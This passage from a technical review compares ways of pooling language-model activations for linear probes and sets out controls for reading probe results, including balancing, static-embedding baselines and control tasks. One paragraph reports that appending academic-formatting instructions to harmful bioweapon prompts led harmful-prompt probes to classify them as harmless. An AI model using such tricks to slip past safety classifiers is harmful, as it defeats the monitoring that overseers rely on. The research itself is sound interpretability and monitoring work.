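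The three summaries affect a linear probe's score differently. For example, a probe with weights (1, −1, 0) gives the three tokens scores of 9, −3 and 3. Its score for the mean vector is 3, the average of the token scores. Its score for the maximum is 9 − 4 = 5, which doesn't match any token's score because the 9 and the 4 come from different tokens.

Like the largest value within a vector, the maximum over tokens depends on the choice of axes. If all the vectors were rotated, a linear probe on the mean or the last vector could adjust its weights and do as well as before, but a probe on the maximum generally could not. The maximum also ignores strongly negative values, so the −2 in the example does not affect it.

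### When each method should win

Suppose a probe reads a single coordinate in texts of 64 tokens. In class A, the values are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In class B, some tokens have a higher mean. The table gives the accuracy of the best threshold when both classes are equally common.

| Difference in class B | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token is 0.3 higher | 88% | 64% | 56% |
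| One earlier token is 6 higher | 65% | 99% | 50% |
| Only the last token is 3 higher | 57% | 75% | 93% |

Averaging works best when the evidence is weak but spread through the text, because averaging over 64 tokens cancels most of the noise. This might be true of a news item's topic, since many of the words relate to it. Averaging also dilutes a single strong signal by a factor of 64, so the maximum is better for detecting one telling phrase, such as a threat in a long, otherwise harmless message. The last token works best when the model has gathered information about the property there, for instance because predicting the next word requires it.

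Real tokens are not independent, because attention copies information from a phrase to later tokens. Evidence from one phrase may therefore appear at many tokens, which can make the differences between the methods smaller than in this example.

### Averages and last tokens in small models

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also compared averaging over tokens with taking the last token, on the four tasks where PC1 alone had been useless. The probes used the sparse-autoencoder features most informative about each task's labels. The table gives the average accuracy over the four tasks.

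| Model | Mean, 1 feature | Mean, 20 features | Mean, 100 features | Mean, full vector | Last token, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 59.10% | 75.14% | 78.99% | 80.02% | 63.49% |
| Pythia-160M | 55.61% | 73.66% | 77.82% | 79.19% | 55.92% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.43% | 78.75% | 82.63% | 83.89% | 65.11% |

With 20 features, averaging leads by 12 to 18 percentage points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the averages cover at most the first 64 tokens of a text, while the last-token probes use inputs of up to 128 tokens. The extra text should mostly favour the last token. But cutting a long review off at 128 tokens can leave the last token in the middle of a sentence, where its activations may not reflect the review's overall verdict well.

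Using sparse features puts the last token at a bigger disadvantage than an average. These autoencoders allow at most 64 active features per token, out of 3,072 in the two smaller models, so many of the 20 chosen features will be zero at any one token. An average over a text includes every feature that was active anywhere in it. The last token's low scores could mean that 20 features are too few to describe a single token, even if its full vector contains the answer. The study didn't test this, because its full-vector probes all used averages.

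The last token may also have massive activations. At such tokens, the autoencoder uses nearly all its active features to reconstruct PC1, which leaves few for the content of the text. When the researchers trained autoencoders on activations without PC1, last-token accuracy in Pythia-160M rose from 55.92% to 61.78%. Accuracy hardly changed in GPT-2, where only the first token has massive activations. But it also did not improve in Pythia-1.4B, where we would expect a gain if the same explanation held.

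Adding features helps most when there are few. Always choosing the largest class would give 38.7% accuracy. A single feature achieves 39% to 49% of the full vector's gain over this baseline, 20 features achieve 86% to 89%, and 100 features about 97%. A single feature scores low partly because it may distinguish too few classes. If it only separates texts where it is active from texts where it isn't, the probe can name at most two of the four news topics, so its accuracy on that task cannot exceed 50%. The steep rise to 20 features shows that these properties are spread over several directions, but not over all 768 or 2,048.

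Ennadir and colleagues tested full vectors, which avoids the problem with sparse features. They trained their own model of GPT-2's size, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its pooled output. Two of the tasks in the table are classifying banking queries and classifying tweets. The third is predicting the next word of a children's story, and a prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the classifier's top ten.

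| Task | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking queries | 86.5% | 83.0% | 45.5% |
| Tweets | 68.6% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| Next token in a story | 38.8% | 36.0% | 84.6% |

Ennadir and colleagues also trained a model of nearly the same size with a different attention formula. On the banking queries, its last token scored only 17.0%, although its average scored 86.9%, slightly more than the standard model's average. The information stored at the last token seems to depend on the model's design much more than the information stored across all tokens does. The result for stories is expected, since the model predicts the next word from the last token's vector.

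They also derive upper limits on how much the pooled vector can change when the input changes slightly. Compared with the last token, the limit is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ for the mean and larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$ for the maximum, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For 64 tokens, both factors are 8. They conclude that averaging suits tasks that depend on the whole text. However, the limits describe the worst case, and a strong reaction is only useful if it is to differences that matter for the task. On both classification tasks, the maximum did worse than the mean.

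### The maximum works better on sparse features

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported early evidence for max pooling in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. Taking each feature's maximum over the prompt worked better than reading the last token on synthetic test prompts, but worse on a dataset called "human".

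Bricken and colleagues did not know why, but suggested overfitting. The maximum gives the probe about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and their synthetic training data contained misleading patterns. For example, one feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless prompts. When they appended such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the probes classified almost all of them as harmless. Max pooling makes this kind of mistake easy because a single phrase anywhere in the text is enough to raise a feature's maximum, and later text cannot lower it. They described this work as preliminary and called both methods lossy.

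A year later, Tillman and Mossing compared the methods on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). They used probes to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Max pooling clearly helped probes on sparse features but made probes on raw activations worse. They point out that a maximum only makes sense if the individual axes mean something. A sparse feature is usually zero, so its maximum shows whether the feature was ever strongly active. A raw coordinate mixes many properties and is generally nonzero, so its maximum over hundreds of tokens may come from a token unrelated to the property being probed.

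The advantage on sparse features may also say more about the methods they competed with. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, at first found such features promising for probes that read several tokens, but then got similar results without an autoencoder. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the advantage shrank once the comparison included attention pooling on full vectors. In its simplest form, attention pooling is a weighted average with learned weights:

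$$z = \sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

Training adjusts the vector $q$ so that informative tokens get larger weights $\alpha_t$. The weighted average equals the ordinary mean when $q = 0$ and can pick out a single token when $q$ is large, so it can handle evidence that is spread across many tokens or concentrated in one. In the GPT-2 model that Ennadir and colleagues trained, a version of attention pooling scored 87.0% on banking queries and 70.8% on tweets, only slightly better than the mean.

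Some researchers take the maximum of a probe's scores instead of the maximum of each coordinate. In the three-token example, that would give 9 instead of 5. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tried this with directions fitted at the last token, and the maximum did worse than the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. This shows that a probe made for the last token doesn't transfer well to the rest of a text. The study did not fit directions to the other tokens, so it didn't test how well a probe trained for all tokens would do.

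### Getting the model to gather the evidence

Tillman and Mossing found that the last token did best on film reviews, and suggest that the model collects the sentiment there while the other tokens mostly add noise. Averaging the tokens' vectors, after scaling each to length 1, was substantially worse than using the last token. The results in GPT-2 and Pythia were the opposite.

Size alone probably does not explain the difference, since Llama3-8B's last token scored only 45.1% on the banking queries, against 87.6% for its average. The chat format is another possible explanation. A chat model has to start its reply right after the user's message, so it is useful for its activations to represent what the message is about by that point. This is less useful at a final full stop for a model that only continues text.

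Tillman and Mossing prompted the model to assess a property by adding a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence. They then trained the probe on the last token of this longer input. This improved accuracy, especially when there were few training examples. However, the probe no longer uses a summary of the original text's activations, because the last token's activations also depend on the question. The method is useful for monitoring, but it is weaker evidence about what the model represents without the question.

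The most systematic comparison so far, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), found much smaller differences. It tested 19 pooling methods on 17 properties of text in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using passages that were mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. The mean had an average AUROC of 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the maximum 0.748. The first token scored 0.502, no better than guessing.

These averages hide a problem with hedging, contrast and causation, which often depend on a single word, such as "perhaps" or "because", and so should favour the maximum. Agarwal tested these properties by pairing passages with copies that had such words removed. The AUROC was 0.39 to 0.41, which Agarwal describes as near chance, but with 1,400 training passages it is clearly below 0.5. The likely reason is that some passages were in the training part while their copies were in the test part. A probe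 that has memorised a passage's label will give the near-identical copy the same label, which is wrong because the copy has the opposite one. So the benchmark is little help in judging whether the maximum is better at finding a single telling word.

### Recognising genre from average activations

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, used averages to predict the genre of a text from the activations of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained a range of standard classifiers at each layer and scored them on two datasets:

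| | Generated text | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 5 | 8 |
| Largest class | Instructional, 1,159 texts | News reports, 6,992 texts |
| Smallest class | Code, 290 texts | Instructional, 214 texts |
| Macro F1 from always naming the largest class | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Best macro F1 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the large gap to the web dataset having more classes and to those classes being similar. Code is easy to tell from a story, but even people often struggle to tell an opinion piece from a personal blog or a persuasive text. Macro F1 also adds to the gap because it weights all eight classes equally, so instructional texts determine an eighth of the score even though only about 43 of them would be in the web test set.

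The generated dataset was also easier because of how the researchers made it. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B wrote the texts, GPT-4 divided them into passages and labelled them, and people removed passages with wrong labels, which probably eliminated many borderline cases. The 3,914 passages came from 669 prompts, or about six per prompt. If the researchers split the data by passage, the training set contained other passages from the same text for most test passages, often of the same genre. A probe could then get the right answer by recognising the story. The score of 0.98 is therefore a poor guide to performance on text from other sources.

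As a control, they trained the same classifiers on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights. The classifiers trained on the real model did better on both datasets, and their scores rose with depth. They conclude that their probes rely on true representations rather than spurious correlations.

Only part of that follows. Even a random model preserves a lot of information when a probe reads averages. Before the first layer, the average vector is

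$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} h_{t} = \sum_{v} \frac{c_v}{n}\, e_v$$

where $c_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs in the text and $e_v$ is its embedding. This is a compressed word count, and it stays one if the embeddings are random. Word counts go a long way towards separating code from stories, so the random model is a serious baseline, and beating it shows that training made genre easier to read. But a misleading cue, such as a stock phrase that Mistral uses whenever it writes instructions, is part of the text itself. Training can make that cue easier to read too, and the real model would then beat the random one for the wrong reason.

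## Controls that show what a successful probe means

A probe that classifies texts better than chance has found some difference between the classes, but not necessarily the one the researcher meant to test. Genre can correlate with stock phrases, Japanese text with longer token sequences, and almost any property of a text with the length of its activation vectors. To rule out such an explanation, researchers can match the classes on the suspected confound or test how well a probe does without the model's activations.

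### Balancing the classes on summary statistics

*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) studied whether activations reveal when a model learned something. The researchers replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about them in stages, so some aliases appeared in training earlier than others. Then they asked the model what an alias means and trained linear probes on its activations. With six stages, the probes distinguished first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with about 90% accuracy, even for aliases that were not in the probes' training data. Accuracy was 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels, used the model from before fine-tuning, or mixed the data from all stages together from the start.

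Early and late aliases also differed in simple statistics. In a model fine-tuned in two stages, the average activation norm at the last token was 15.43 for early aliases and 16.14 for late ones, a gap of 0.635 standard deviations. If both groups are Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold on the norm alone would be right about 62% of the time. The probes might therefore have relied partly on the norm.

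To test this, the researchers computed the norm, the maximum and the four moments of every vector. They divided the range of each statistic into $N$ intervals, which gives $N^6$ bins, and discarded examples at random until each bin contained as many early aliases as late ones. They then trained a new probe on the remaining examples. The table illustrates the procedure with invented counts for two statistics, each divided into two intervals.

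| Norm | Kurtosis | Early | Late | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Low | High | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| High | Low | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| High | High | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Before balancing, the rule "low norm means early" is right for 700 of the 1,000 examples. After balancing, it is right for half, and so is any other rule based on these bins. Balancing each statistic separately would not guarantee this. If norm and kurtosis were both high or both low in every early example, but one was high and the other low in every late example, each statistic alone could have the same distribution in both groups, while the two together would identify the group perfectly.

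Discarding data can lower a probe's accuracy by itself, so the researchers also trained a probe on a random subset of the same size. They tested both probes on the same held-out aliases. The researchers plotted the accuracies as curves without listing the scores, but they described the differences:

| Statistics balanced | Accuracy compared with a random subset |
|---|---|
| Norm, maximum and four moments of the activations | Lower at 2 of the last 10 token positions |
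| Seven statistics of the next-token prediction, such as its entropy | Lower at the same 2 positions, by more |
| Likelihood and entropy at earlier tokens | Almost the same at most positions |
| Uncertainty, diversity and length of 20 sampled continuations | Several percentage points lower at most positions |

How much this proves depends on the number of intervals. At the last token, balancing the six activation statistics left 3,958 training examples with 5 intervals, 1,469 with 20, and 14 with 65. With 5 intervals, two vectors in the same interval can differ noticeably in norm. With 65, neither probe can learn much from 14 examples, so we would expect similar scores whatever the explanation. The settings in between are the most informative.

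At the third-to-last token, probes reached about 70% accuracy even though early and late aliases had the same average norm, 11.31, so a difference in average norm can't explain that accuracy.

These results show that a probe on full vectors can do without the norm at the last token, even though that norm differs between the groups. They don't measure how much information the statistics contain. The same procedure could test whether the histograms in Levinson's data contain more than the norm. This would be true if the histogram classifier could still tell apart sentences about two subjects when their norms matched.

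### How much static word embeddings predict

Balancing only removes differences that the researchers thought to measure. A probe trained on the text alone, without the model's activations, is a broader check because it can use any information in the words.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used static word embeddings as a control. These assign each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. The task was to predict the coordinates of 39,585 places and the year of death of 37,539 historical figures from their names. Earlier research had taken the success of such probes on Llama-2 as evidence that it has an internal model of the world. Barenholtz averaged the embeddings of the words in each name and compared these averages with the activations of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B at the name's last token.

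The embeddings have 300 coordinates and the activations have thousands, so a regression on activations has an advantage. Barenholtz therefore also reduced the activations to their first 300 principal components. The table gives $R^2$ on held-out names.

| Input | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe embeddings | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec embeddings | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
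| Pythia-2.8B, average of the name's token embeddings | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 300 components | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-2.8B, all coordinates | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, 300 components | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B, all coordinates | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

At equal dimension, GloVe achieves 64% to 75% of Pythia's $R^2$ and 55% to 66% of Llama's. Dimension explains little of the gap, since reducing the models' dimension lowers their $R^2$ by at most 0.03. The models clearly add something beyond the words, but much less than comparing their $R^2$ with zero would suggest.

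The last row shows that a probe can score well without distinguishing between places in the same country. Guessing the average location of the right country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time, predictions from every input were worse than guessing the mean coordinates.

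Part of the models' lead comes from working out which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles, each belonging to one particular place or person. For places with an article vector, these vectors predicted both coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.79, about the same as Pythia's 0.77 and 0.81. Pythia's median error was about half as large, at 1,192 km compared with 2,448 km, so a few very large errors probably pulled its $R^2$ down. The article vectors also had two advantages: Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place, and the dataset's place names come from Wikipedia.

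Another of Barenholtz's tests is closer to Levinson's task. It used stories by a language model that was told to write about characters feeling one of twelve emotions without naming the emotion. Averaged word embeddings identified the emotion in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 11.2% for always guessing the most common emotion. Subjects such as economics or American football have an even more distinctive vocabulary, so static embeddings would probably recognise them well.

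A probe's lead also depends on the baseline it is compared with. On sentences describing pain, classifiers reached an AUROC of at most 0.73 using surface features such as keywords, 0.85 to 0.88 using static embeddings, and 0.91 to 1.00 using the best layers of 25 language models. The models' lead looks about twice as large against the weaker baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts only a probe's lead over the strongest baseline as evidence about the model.

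For some properties, probes on activations clearly outperform probes on word counts. Lee and Kondor report an AUROC of 0.97 for predicting sentiment from activations, compared with 0.83 from counts of words and word pairs. They attribute the difference to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

### Random labels that a probe can only memorize

A probe with many weights can also get a high score by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so every "dog" might count as an adverb in both training and test sentences. A probe can only learn these tags by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy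 on the random ones.

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and on an untrained network that received ELMo's initial word vectors.

| Probe and input | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

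The MLP probe is barely more accurate than the linear one but far better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The last two rows show why a control task and an untrained model are not interchangeable. Accuracy alone suggests that training adds almost nothing to the second layer. But individual words are harder for a probe to identify there than in the untrained network, so the probe must get more of its accuracy from something other than memorized words.

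Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language, because they give a word like "love" the same tag every time, although it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the probe reads activations from a model with random weights. That accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize.

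Many studies use a simpler control and shuffle the labels text by text. This leaves no rule that carries over to the test set, so a sound probe should end up at guessing. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how little that rules out. The task was to recognise ten emotions in written descriptions:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled training labels | 10.6% |
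| Word counts, weighted towards rarer words | 54.6% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

Compared with shuffled labels, layer 11 leads by 53 points. Compared with word counts, it leads by 9. The four controls answer different questions:

| Control | What changes | What a high control score means |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The label of each text | There is probably a mistake in the data or code |
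| Control task | The label of each word | The probe can memorize labels word by word |
| Untrained model | The model's weights | The architecture and the input tokens are enough |
| Text-only classifier | The probe's input | The words are enough |

Researchers can adapt control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that separate successful from failed states in a model's reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe might score well by detecting only the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the success rate there. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

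### A proposed test for GPT-2 and Pythia

The rest of this section proposes an experiment. Levinson's two versions of the classifier differed both in which values they used and in how they combined them, so the gain from the tails has several possible causes. The experiment would change one thing at a time, using the same six models and 24,000 sentences, and then use AG News to check the results on human-written text.

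All inputs go to the same kind of classifier, a logistic regression that gives each class $c$ the score

$$\text{score}_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, z_k$$

where $z_k$ are the input numbers. For a histogram, $z_k$ is the number of activation values in bin $k$. If every weight $w_{c,k}$ were the logarithm of the class's density in that bin, this would be nearly the same as Levinson's sum of log densities. But here training sets the weights, so it can reduce those that count the same evidence repeatedly. An empty bin simply contributes zero, so layers with few tail values need no special rule.

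| Input | Numbers given to the classifier |
|---|---|
| All values | Counts in 50 bins |
| Tail values | Counts in the outer bins, which hold 1% of training values at each end |
| Central values | Counts in the remaining bins |
| Thinned central values | The same, after randomly discarding central values until about as many remain as in the tails |
| Tail values with their coordinates | The full vector with every central value set to zero |
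| Full vectors | All 768 to 2,048 coordinates |

The researcher uses the same bin edges for every class and sets them separately for each layer from the training sentences, without using labels. In GPT-2 Small, the tails then contain about 15 values per vector. Setting central values to zero removes them only if the researcher first subtracts each layer's median value.

For every type of input, the researcher computes the input for each token, averages over the sentence's tokens, trains one classifier per layer and averages the predicted probabilities over layers. For full vectors, the averaging over tokens is ordinary mean pooling. The inputs with coordinates contain many more numbers than the histograms, so a second run would reduce them to 50 principal components fitted on the training sentences, as Barenholtz did with 300 components.

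Every comparison should be run both with and without the first token. For Pythia, a third run should leave out all activation vectors whose norm is more than ten times the median, because dropping the first token is not enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, even with contexts of up to 512 tokens, the first principal component still accounts for 87.1% of the variance in Pythia-160M after the first token is dropped.

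Token counts need matching because an average over a short sentence gives the first token more weight. For most classes, the researcher can keep the same number of sentences of each length from each. Japanese sentences may be too long for this to leave enough data, so one separate run would cut all sentences to the same number of tokens, and another would leave out Japanese.

A classifier that predicts attributes trains on sentences about eight subjects and is tested on the two held out, and five such splits cover all ten subjects. A classifier that predicts subjects trains on nine attributes and is tested on the other three. Testing the subject classifier on Japanese after training it only on other attributes would be especially informative, because a text-only classifier would have almost no familiar words to use. Success would therefore suggest that the activations represent the subject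 similarly in both languages.

A suitable control task for this dataset is to randomly reassign the ten subject labels within each attribute, so the label "economics" might mean football in Spanish texts and effective altruism in lower-case texts. With an ordinary random split, a classifier that only recognises each of the 120 subject-attribute pairs would do as well on these labels as on the real ones. The other baselines are text-only classifiers and copies of the models with random weights.

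To compute confidence intervals, the researcher repeats the splits with different groupings and resamples whole subjects or attributes instead of single sentences. Barenholtz did the same with countries and centuries. With ten subjects the intervals will be wide, but comparing two inputs on the same test sentences removes much of the noise.

### What each result would mean

| Result | Explanation it supports |
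|---|---|
| Scores fall to guessing after matching token counts | The histograms mainly reflected sentence length |
| Scores fall sharply without the first token | The signal came from massive activations |
| Text-only classifiers do as well on the same splits | The model may add nothing to the words |
| Scores are high on random splits and reassigned labels but low on held-out topics | The classifier recognised particular subject-attribute pairs |
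| All values do at least as well as the tails | Levinson's gain came from the scoring rule |
| Tails beat all values, but thinned central values do as well as the tails | Fewer values help, and being extreme does not matter |
| Tails beat both versions of the central values, and adding coordinates helps a lot | The class shifts a few particular coordinates |
| Tails beat both versions of the central values, and adding coordinates does not help | Magnitude coding is possible |
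| Full vectors clearly beat tail values with coordinates | Much of the information is in the smaller values |
| Full vectors and tail values with coordinates do equally well | The tails contain most of what a linear probe can use |

Several of these results can occur together. For example, Spanish might depend on tokens while subjects depend on shifted coordinates, so the analysis should report each class separately as well as the average.

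A small gain from adding coordinates could mean either that the information is coded in magnitudes or that the size of a tail value already reveals its coordinate. Training the probe on a random half of the coordinates and testing it on the other half, as suggested earlier, would distinguish between these explanations.

A histogram can also contain information that a linear probe on full vectors cannot use, such as the variance. Giving the classifier both inputs would show whether this information helps. Barenholtz made a similar comparison by adding static embeddings to the models' activations, which raised $R^2$ by at most 0.01. If the histogram added as little, it would be a compressed version of the information already in the probe's input. A clear gain on held-out topics would mean that the spread or shape of the values carries extra information, and balancing the classes on norm would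 show whether the gain comes from more than the norm.

The design would also help explain why Levinson's tails-only version failed in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. If the tails work in those models once empty bins are no longer a problem, the rule for layers with few tail values probably caused the earlier failure. If the tails fail again while full vectors succeed, the full vectors contain the information outside the tails.
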